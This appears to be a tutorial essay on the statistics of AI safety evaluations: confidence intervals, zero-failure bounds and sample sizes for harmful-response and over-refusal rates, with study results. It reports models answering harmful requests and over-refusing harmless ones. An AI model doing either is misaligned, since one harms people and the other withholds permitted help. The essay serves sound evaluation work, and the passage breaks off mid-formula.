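# Estimating AI behavioural failure rates from small evaluation sets

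## What a failure rate counts and why a small set blurs it

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model responds to requests, such as whether it helps someone plan a fraud or refuses to answer a harmless medical question. Evaluators send a set of prompts to a large language model (a program that generates text in reply to text), and a judge, which may be a person or another model, labels each response. The evaluators then publish the percentage of responses labelled bad, often in the system card, the safety document that a developer issues with a new model.

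Readers want to learn the failure rate from that percentage, meaning the probability that a model's response to a prompt of a stated kind shows a stated unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it with the observed rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of responses scored. The gap between the two rates may not matter much with many thousands of well-chosen prompts, but it matters a great deal with a few dozen, and a percentage reported alone doesn't show how large the gap might be.

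A hypothetical model, Model A, receives 40 harmful requests, responds to each once, and gives 4 harmful responses. Its observed failure rate is 4/40, or 10%.

### Why the count would change

Suppose someone repeated the test on Model A. Four failures would be a plausible result, but so would two or six.

Part of the reason is that a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Language models normally choose each next word by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words, and a random seed fixes the sequence of draws. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how much this affects refusals by sending 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model received each prompt 20 times, across four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled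 every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced responses with different labels. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, this happened for 5% to 12% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and some inconsistency in the judge.

Those figures overstate the instability of a harmful response rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully), because a change from refusal to partial answer also counts as a flip. Other models may also be steadier. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and the model's refusal behaviour stayed the same across runs for nearly all of them.

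The choice of prompts also affects the count. When Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, the 112 about copyrighted text had a full-compliance rate of 45.9%, the highest of any category, while the 15 about self-harm drew almost the same label every time. Two evaluators testing the same model with 40 harmful requests each could report quite different rates if one included ten requests about song lyrics and the other included none.

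The standard way to put a number on all this is the binomial model. Treat each response as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "failure" with probability p, and treat the tosses as independent. The probability of exactly x failures in n responses is then

P(x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways of picking x responses out of n. Put p = 0.1 and n = 40, as if the invented Model A's 10% were exactly right. Four is the likeliest count, yet it turns up in only 21% of repeats. Counts from two to six, which are observed rates from 5% to 15%, make up 82% of them. About one repeat in twelve gives no failures or a single one, and one in ten gives seven or more.

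The standard error condenses this spread into one figure. It is the standard deviation of the observed rate over imagined repeats of the test:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, evaluators use the observed rate in its place. For Model A, this gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points, which is nearly half the observed rate. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many prompts. The substitution doesn't work when there are no observed failures, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty from 40 responses.

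Even if some requests are far likelier than others to draw a harmful answer, the failure count is binomial when the evaluator draws each prompt at random from a large pool and sends it once. Each response then fails with the same probability p, which is the pool's average. The assumption that responses fail independently is easier to violate. If forty requests come from rewording eight templates five ways, rewordings of the same template tend to fail together, and the real spread exceeds 4.7 points. Removing near-duplicates before testing, as Larsen did, reduces this problem.

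### Which outcomes the rate counts

In practice, figures called failure rates or refusal rates cover at least four different outcomes, though "failure" has meant only one thing so far.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a harmful answer | harmful compliance (a failure) | rare, and also a failure |
| Model gives a safe answer | acceptable | the desired result |
| Model refuses | acceptable | over-refusal (a failure) |

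Model A's invented 10% is a harmful response rate, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful requests. It does not show how many of the other 36 responses were refusals and how many were safe answers, such as a reply to a question about poisons that explains how to reach emergency services. It also does not show how often Model A declines harmless requests. That share is the over-refusal rate, and an evaluator needs a separate set of prompts to measure it.

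Benchmarks have often tested only harmful requests or only harmless ones. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) put 440 unsafe requests to 56 models and labelled each response as either fulfilment or refusal. A program that replied to everything with the same apology would have a fulfilment rate of zero, the best possible score. Pooling harmful and harmless requests into a single refusal rate is no better, because it hides which kind a model refused. Suppose two more invented models each receive 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. If one refuses 36 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless, while the other refuses 16 harmful and 20 harmless, both have a refusal rate of 45%.

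Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, kept the measures apart in an audit of 21 open-weight models. Their judge sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and they computed refusals on benign prompts and unsafe compliance on toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a set built largely from harmless prompts that sound dangerous, five of the models came out like this:

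| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B perform almost identically on harmful requests, but Llama refuses harmless ones about fourteen times as often. Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts, so ranking these models by how often they refuse would put it at the safe end, even though it gives harmful answers to more than a tenth of toxic prompts.

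Across all 21 models, Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between refusal rate and harmful response rate, and they conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. That conclusion is slightly too strong for a sample of 21 models. By the usual calculation, the result is compatible with an underlying correlation from roughly −0.45 to 0.4, and several of the models are closely related. The harmful response rates are also less reliable than the refusal rates, because a second judge agreed closely with the first on refusals but poorly on harm. The individual models' pairs of rates are better evidence than the correlation, and they are enough to show that one rate cannot be inferred from the other.

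Two large developers now report how their models handle both harmful and legitimate requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 5's rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and over-refusal of benign ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

Even "refusal" needs a definition before anyone can count it. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and offered no substantive information. By that rule, GPT-4o refused in 16 of 3,600 responses (0.44%), and 14 of the 16 were in Swahili or Zulu. A rule that also counted answers heavily qualified with warnings could well give a higher figure from the same transcripts. A different mix of languages would also have changed the overall percentage.

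### Responses that fall out of the denominator

Some responses can't be labelled, such as an empty string, a timeout or a sentence that stops halfway, and the failure rate depends on how the evaluator handles them. Suppose another model receives 50 harmful requests and returns 4 harmful answers, 36 acceptable responses and 10 blanks. Dividing by all 50 treats every blank as safe and gives 4/50, or 8%. Dropping the blanks assumes they would have failed as often as the rest and gives 4/40, or 10%. Counting every blank as harmful gives 14/50, or 28%.

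The right figure depends on why the blanks occurred, so it can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone. If a safety filter cut the reply off and the filter is part of the system under test, the blank is a protective outcome and belongs in the denominator. If the network failed, the evaluator should send the request again. Dropping blanks is damaging when they cluster on the most dangerous requests, because this removes the hardest part of the test while the resulting percentage still looks sound.

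Incoherent text can also distort a failure rate. In Larsen's experiment, the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, occurred at the highest temperature. Larsen suggests that the models may have been producing text too garbled to help with anything harmful, rather than behaving more safely. An evaluator who scores gibberish as a non-failure will record this as an improvement. Evaluators can easily address this by publishing the number of requests sent, responses scored, and responses dropped, with the reason for each exclusion.

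### Three targets for one percentage

Even with a clean count and agreed labels, the 10% is ambiguous unless we specify which prompts it covers. Each prompt has its own probability θ that the model's response is a failure, and averaging θ over different collections of prompts gives different failure rates to estimate.

The rate on these exact prompts is the average of θ over the 40 requests. The rate on the wider kind of prompt is the average over all the requests that the 40 represent, such as every request for help with fraud that a person might plausibly write. For scores on test questions, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The rate in deployment is the average over the requests real users send, in the proportions they send them, with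 the deployed model's filters and standing instructions in place.

The same count has a different uncertainty for each target. If an evaluator sends the same n prompts again, once each, the variance of the observed rate is

[ p(1 − p) − Var(θ) ] / n

where p is now the average of θ over the set and Var(θ) is the variance of θ from prompt to prompt. Consider two invented stories behind Model A's 4 failures in 40. In one, four of the requests always draw a harmful response and the other 36 never do. Rerunning the set gives four failures every time, and the standard error for these exact prompts is zero. In the other, every request has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response, and the standard error is the full 4.7 points. One response per prompt cannot separate the two stories. For the wider kind of prompt the standard error is 4.7 points in both, because a new evaluator would draw new requests.

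An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal about the prompts in a small curated set, especially by collecting several responses to each. The results can also be used to estimate the failure rate for the wider kind of prompt, within that standard error, to the extent that the evaluator chose the prompts in a way that resembles a random draw. Curators seldom choose prompts this way, and instead pick requests that are difficult or vivid, or that an earlier model got wrong. The binomial formula doesn't account for this selection.

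We can infer very little about deployment from the set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures for both hard cases and ordinary traffic. On a set of hard conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly, GPT-5.5 avoided output that broke the harassment policy 82.2% of the time, a failure rate of 17.8%. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break the policy. The failure rate on the hard conversations was more than 300 times the estimated rate for ordinary traffic.

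The two figures estimate different things, so their ratio does not show that the hard prompts are 300 times harder. The hard set consists of conversations in which harassment is at issue, while the traffic figure counts every turn in its denominator, and most turns are presumably about something else. The 0.056% is also an indirect estimate. OpenAI took de-identified conversations with the previous model, regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.5 and labelled the results automatically. It calls the method experimental, with sometimes significant biases, and expects the real rate to be lower because the estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI repeats for GPT-6 Astra that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

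How often a model responds harmfully in use also depends on how often it receives requests like those in the test set. If one in 1,000 requests to the invented Model A were of that kind, and no others led to harmful responses, a 10% failure rate would mean one harmful response in every 10,000 requests. If the share were one in 100,000, it would mean one in a million. The 40 prompts don't measure that share, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

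### Prior, posterior and the Beta distribution

Many methods for small samples combine the count with something already known or assumed about the failure rate. They use the Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior". A prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible failure rate, such as 1% or 10%, is before we see the count. A posterior is the same kind of distribution after we see the count. We calculate the posterior by multiplying the prior plausibility of each rate by the probability of the observed count if that rate were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

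The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for rates. It is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the mean of the distribution is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it gives every value equal weight. For a given mean, the curve gets narrower as a + b increases.

The convenience shows when the data arrive. The binomial probability of x failures in n responses contains the factor p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying it by the Beta curve just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

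Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The parameters a and b act like counts of failures and non-failures already observed. Their sum, the prior weight κ, is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to.

Kher and colleagues apply this update separately to each harmful prompt in their test, which gives each prompt its own Beta posterior for the probability of a refusal. They then combine the posteriors into summaries such as the average or the lowest refusal probability in the set. The same update works for a single rate across a whole kind of prompt. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the invented Model A's 4 failures in 40 lead to Beta(5, 37), with a mean of 5/42, or 11.9%, and a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The mean is above the observed 10% because the flat prior counts as one failure and one non-failure, which pulls the estimate slightly toward 50%.

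An evaluator who believes that models like this rarely fail might start from Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% and a weight of 20 observations. The same 40 responses then give Beta(5, 55), with a mean of 8.3%. With 40 failures in 400 responses, the two starting points would give means of 10.2% and 9.8%.

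## Putting an interval around one observed rate

The invented Model A's 4 failures in 40 give an observed rate of 10% with a standard error of 4.7 points. An interval gives a range of failure rates compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If the evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of true 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. The share of a method's intervals that actually contain the true rate is its coverage, which can fall far below the stated level for small sets and low rates.

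### Four methods and one count

The most familiar method is the normal approximation, or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p̂:

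p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ), with z = 1.96

For the invented Model A this is 10% ± 9.3 points, or 0.7% to 19.3%.

The formula puts the observed rate into the standard error as though it were the true one. Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but avoids that substitution. It takes each candidate rate p in turn, works out the standard error that p itself would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

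(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p) / n

This is a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for Model A is 4.0% to 23.1%. It extends further above 10% than below it because the standard error grows as the rate rises from zero. The standard error would be 3.1 percentage points at a true rate of 4.0% and 6.7 points at 23.1%.

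Statisticians call Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a normal curve. The lower end of the interval is the failure rate at which 4 or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of repeats, and the upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. For x failures in n trials, software computes these ends as the 2.5% point of the Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x). Model A's interval is 2.8% to 23.7%.

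The fourth method takes the Beta posterior and cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), Model A's posterior is Beta(5, 37) and the interval runs from 4.1% to 23.1%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), has the weight of one observation instead of two, and gives a posterior of Beta(4.5, 36.5) and an interval from 3.5% to 22.0%. These are credible intervals, which means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate lies inside. Many people wrongly read confidence intervals this way.

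| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| Wilson | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 4.1% | 23.1% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 3.5% | 22.0% |

Suppose Model A's hypothetical developer will release it only if the whole interval lies below 20%. Model A passes with the Wald interval and fails with the other four. Now suppose an outside reviewer raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies above 3%. The Wilson interval and both Beta posterior intervals would trigger the alarm, while Wald and Clopper-Pearson would not. For limits of 5%, 10% or 25%, all five intervals lead to the same decision. The choice of method matters when a limit falls near one end of the interval, but no method makes up for having only 40 prompts, since all five intervals are between 18 and 21 percentage points wide.

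### Why the normal approximation fails near zero

Model A's 10% is high for a harmful response rate. Three of the five models tabulated earlier from Hasan and Biswas's audit had rates of 0.3% or less, and the Wald interval performs worst at rates this low.

The Wald interval is unreliable here because it uses p̂ in place of p to calculate the standard error. When a sample happens to contain fewer failures than expected, both p̂ and the standard error are too low, so the interval is centred too low and is too narrow. With 1 failure in 40, Wald gives −2.3% to 7.3%, while Wilson gives 0.4% to 12.9%. Wald's lower end is below zero for any count from one to three in 40, and cutting it off at zero still leaves the upper end too low. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval is just the point 0%.

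McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, calculated how often this matters. For a given true rate and number of observations, they added up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true rate. This gives the coverage exactly, without simulation. For nominal 95% intervals and 40 observations they found:

| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
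|---|---|---|
| Wald | 91.4% | 33.1% |
| Wilson | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.0% | 99.3% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 40 trials is 0.99^40, or 66.9%. Whenever that happens, the Wald interval is the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate. This is why the interval covers the true rate only 33.1% of the time.

At a true rate of 10%, Wald's coverage falls slightly short, at 91.4%, and almost all of its misses are too low. The interval lies wholly below the true rate in 8.0% of repeats (those with zero or one failure) and wholly above it in only 0.5%. This is the worse direction for a safety evaluation, because an interval that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. Wilson's interval misses more often in the other direction, lying wholly below the true rate in 1.5% of repeats and wholly above it in 4.2%.

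Adding a few more prompts doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. At a true rate of 10%, McGrath and Burke put it at 87.6% with 20 observations, 80.9% with 30, 91.4% with 40 and 87.9% with 50. The failure count must be a whole number, so the range of counts whose intervals contain the true rate changes in jumps as the set grows. Coverage oscillates for this reason with every method, although with Wilson and Clopper-Pearson it does so around or above 95%. A common textbook rule allows the normal approximation once the expected numbers of failures and non-failures are both at least five. Fifty observations at 10% just meet that rule, yet Wald's coverage there is 87.9%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) had already called such rules misleading and recommended Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples.

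McGrath and Burke partly defend Wald by noting that if the evaluator also requires a margin of error no more than half the rate, the necessary sample is so large that the methods perform similarly. This takes about 160 observations for a 10% rate and about 1,800 for a 1% rate. I take this as an argument for larger sets rather than for using Wald, because an evaluator with 40 prompts still has to choose an interval.

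The ordinary bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. The evaluator draws 40 responses at random from the 40 observed, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting rates. For pass-or-fail data, however, the number of failures in each resample follows a binomial distribution with p set to the observed rate, so the bootstrap still makes Wald's substitution, though without the bell curve. For Model A, it gives 2.5% to 20.0%. If the original 40 responses contain no failures, every resample contains none, and the interval again shrinks to 0%.

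### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from the range 0 to 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated this with five random seeds. On each dataset they calculated intervals at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

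Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than their nominal levels, and the shortfall was largest in the smallest sets. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level at all four set sizes for Wilson intervals and for intervals from Beta posteriors with a uniform prior.

The 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, and only a tenth of those rates are below 10%. An evaluator who expects rare failures should therefore expect lower coverage. McGrath and Burke calculated that the Wald interval has a coverage of 63.3% for 100 observations and a true rate of 1%.

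The good result for the uniform prior also partly reflects the design of the main simulation. If true rates come from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior, 95% credible intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average, at any sample size. The main simulation met that condition. Bowyer and colleagues also drew true rates from narrower distributions, including one centred on 17%. The credible intervals were then too wide in small sets, though this problem shrank as the sets grew. Wilson's method did not have the same advantage in the main simulation, so its performance there is more informative.

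A later set of simulations concentrates on the sizes that small evaluations typically have. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran them to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package that analyses AI evaluation results. For pass-or-fail data, Arawjo fixed twelve true pass rates between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and size. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

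| Items | Wilson, synthetic | Bootstrap, synthetic | Wilson, real | Bootstrap, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.6% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| 30 | 95.9% | 79.7% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| 80 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 96.2% | 95.3% |

Wald's results nearly matched the bootstrap's, at 69.1% for 15 synthetic items and 91.3% for 100. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a standard small-sample correction, raised the figure for 15 items only to 72.2%. The bootstrap did better on real data, probably because fewer of those benchmarks have scores close to 0% or 100%. This improvement is unlikely to carry over to an evaluation of rare harmful responses, which more closely resembles the extreme synthetic cases.

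The evaluation tool *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) offers a more elaborate bootstrap, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version, which shifts the percentiles to allow for skew. According to its paper, BCa has better coverage than the ordinary bootstrap. On Arawjo's pass-or-fail data, BCa covered the true value slightly less often than the ordinary bootstrap at 15 items (67.8%) and slightly more often at 100 (92.9%). Shifting the percentiles cannot help when every resample is identical. The tool uses Wilson intervals for proportions, so the disagreement has little practical effect here.

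Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics below 15. Arawjo describes the cutoff of 15 as loosely informed by two problems. In tests that compare models, limiting false alarms without missing real differences is hardest at that size, and a method for correcting judge errors performs poorly with very few human labels. The cutoff isn't due to poor coverage by Wilson's interval, which was 95.6% at 15 items. An evaluator with 12 responses can still calculate a Wilson interval, though it will be very wide.

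### Weak points of the better methods

Clopper-Pearson is usually criticised as conservative, meaning its intervals are wider than necessary. Its coverage can't fall below 95% at any true rate, and because counts are whole numbers, it is usually well above that. In Arawjo's synthetic data, its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a modest drawback, while Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because of it. The difference looks larger when measured in prompts. For a margin of 4 percentage points around a 10% rate, McGrath and Burke's formulas require about 300 observations with Clopper-Pearson and 220 with Wilson.

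The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's because it guarantees at least the stated level of confidence, whatever the true rate. Wilson's upper end for Model A is 23.1%. If that were the true rate, 3.0% of repeats would give four failures or fewer, slightly more than the intended 2.5%. Clopper-Pearson raises the upper end to 23.7% to bring this down to 2.5%. The difference is small, but a developer who has promised a stated level of confidence can defend the wider interval without having to argue that coverage is close enough on average.

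Credible intervals depend on the prior. The uniform and Jeffreys priors put Model A's upper end about one point apart, which will affect few decisions. An informative prior can have a much larger effect. With the Beta(1, 19) prior from the earlier example, the interval runs from 2.8% to 16.5%. Model A would now pass the invented 20% limit on the same 40 responses because of what the evaluator believed beforehand. Results from other models might justify such a prior, but the evaluator then also has to defend the choice of those models.

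The uniform prior treats a failure rate between 90% and 100% as just as plausible as one below 10%, so it isn't neutral at low rates. With 10 prompts and a true rate of 2%, a single failure already puts the lower end of the interval at 2.3%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens 82% of the time. This is consistent with Arawjo's results for a simple Bayesian interval, whose coverage averaged 94.9% but fell to 81.0% in the worst case.

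The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall well below its average. Its lowest coverage in Arawjo's simulations was 90.8%, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* reports a low of 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Coverage can be even lower when the true rate is low. With 40 prompts, one failure gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.44%. If the true rate is just under that, the interval contains it only when no failures occur, so coverage drops to 84%. These misses all overstate the failure rate, so they could lead an evaluator to reject a good model but wouldn't make a bad one look safe.

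Every method in this comparison also assumes that responses are independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in games, reports Wilson intervals because several of its rates lie near 0 or 1, but many of its trials share a prompt and a game history. When the researchers resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, the intervals for individual models became 4.1 times as wide at the median. If Model A's 40 requests were rewordings of eight templates, treating them as independent would cause a larger error than using Wald instead of Wilson.

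### A rule for choosing

A good default for a single failure rate from independent responses is to report the Wilson interval with the raw count, as in "4 of 40, 95% interval 4.0% to 23.1%". The Jeffreys interval is equally good for evaluators who prefer a Bayesian method.

Clopper-Pearson is the right choice when a release decision or a public safety claim depends on the interval and its coverage must not fall below the stated level at any true rate. It is also the right choice when no failures are observed and only an upper bound is needed.

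A Beta posterior with an informative prior is justified only when there is evidence for the prior. Printing the uniform or Jeffreys result beside it lets readers see how much the prior contributed.

The Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap are poor choices for small evaluations, and there is little reason to use them for large ones. For 40 failures in 400, the Wald interval is 7.1% to 12.9% and the Wilson interval is 7.4% to 13.3%, and Wilson is no harder to calculate. The evaluator should choose a method before counting the failures, because with 4 failures in 40 and a limit of 20%, an evaluator who chose afterwards could decide whether Model A passes.

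## Choosing the number of prompts and reading a result of no failures

Suppose another hypothetical model receives the same 40 harmful requests as Model A and gives no harmful responses. Its observed failure rate is 0%, but a model that fails 2% of the time would have a 45% chance (0.98^40) of showing no failures in 40 independent trials. The evaluator needs to know which failure rates this result rules out and how many prompts are needed to rule out lower ones.

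### The bound after no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur in only 5% of repeats:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of 40 responses fails, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 7.2%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of repeated 40-response evaluations would contain at least one failure. The two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% error probability equally between its two sides and ends at 8.8%, so evaluators should state which of the two they are reporting.

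Taking logarithms turns the equation into n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut, called the "rule of three", gives 7.5% for 40 responses and 30% for 10, where the exact bound is 25.9%. It is cautious because it always overstates the exact bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and argues against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

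The bound depends heavily on the requests being independent. If the 40 requests are rewordings of eight templates, and all rewordings of a template fail or succeed together, there are only eight independent trials and the bound is 31%.

With no failures in 40 responses, Bayesian bounds are more sensitive to the prior than they were for Model A's 4 failures in 40. The one-sided 95% bound is 7.0% from a uniform prior and about 4.7% from the Jeffreys prior, which concentrates more of its probability near zero. The Beta(1, 19) prior gives 4.95%, the same bound that 59 failure-free responses would give without a prior, because it adds the equivalent of 19 unobserved failure-free responses to the 40 observed ones.

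### How many prompts a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, as the number of failure-free responses needed to put the bound at or below a chosen limit p. The last column of the table gives the number of responses needed if the evaluator allows one failure.

| 95% bound at or below | Responses needed, no failures | Responses needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
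| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that requires zero failures also rejects many good models. For each limit in the table, a model whose true failure rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and a model at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. If the evaluator allows one failure and uses the larger set, which has about 60% more prompts, the model at a tenth of the limit passes 92% of the time.

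The evaluator has to choose between these designs before testing. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 prompts, sees one failure, and then extends the set to 93, hoping for no more failures. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time can now pass with either no failures in 59 prompts or one in 93, so it passes 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

When failures are common enough to count, the aim is usually an interval of a chosen width. For a margin of error m on either side, the usual planning formula is

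n = z² · p(1 − p) / m², with z = 1.96

This formula is the Wald margin rearranged, and it is adequate for planning a set large enough that the interval methods nearly agree. It requires a guess at p, and a small pilot gives only a rough one. If Model A's true failure rate were the invented 10%, a margin of 2 percentage points would take about 860 prompts. If the true rate were at the lower or upper end of the Wilson interval, 4.0% or 23.1%, the same margin would take about 370 or 1,700 prompts. An evaluator who must achieve the target margin should plan for the larger number.

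A fixed margin gets cheaper as the rate falls. One percentage point either side takes about 3,460 prompts at a rate of 10% and 380 at 1%. But a margin of one point around a rate of 0.1% is useless, because it can't separate a model that fails once in 1,000 responses from one that fails ten times as often. At low rates, evaluators need a margin that is a fraction r of the rate itself. Substituting m = rp gives

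n = z² · (1 − p) / (r² · p)

and now p is in the denominator. A margin of one fifth of the rate takes about 860 prompts at 10%, 9,500 at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. At low rates, all of these sets have about the same expected number of failures, a little under 100. The relative standard error of a low rate is roughly 1/√x, where x is the number of failures, so non-failures add almost nothing to relative precision. Model A's four failures give a relative standard error of about one half, and they would do so whether they came from 40 prompts or 40,000.

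### Rates too low for direct counting

A model that handles a million requests a day and has a failure rate of one in a million fails about once a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring even a rate of one in 100,000 takes about a million responses. Those responses would contain only about ten failures.

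*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) formulated the problem that later work on language models builds on, although researchers had already studied a version of it for image classifiers. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare for random sampling. If the probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate in n samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

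Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or piece of a word) a language model's top choice for the next token. Their models were very small, with one to four layers. They obtained reference probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 from more than four billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is common and corrects for the change, gave the best results. Methods that fitted a curve to the model's internal values and extended its tail did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling. A single token is much simpler than a harmful answer, and Wu and Hilton call this part of the setting unrealistic.

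They scored each estimate with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This score depends only on the ratio of p to q, because the difference between two tiny probabilities is always tiny. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which proposes another family of scores, notes that underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates cause false alarms or misdirect auditing effort.

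### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Two prompts that have never produced a failure can still differ greatly in how likely they are to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast behaviour on far more prompts than they test. They measure a failure probability for each prompt. In most of their experiments, they calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to one specified harmful text, which takes much less compute than collecting repeated responses. They use the highest values among m test prompts to predict the highest value among n deployment prompts.

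The method converts each failure probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions log S is close to a straight line at the high end:

log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. Setting S = 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

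ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

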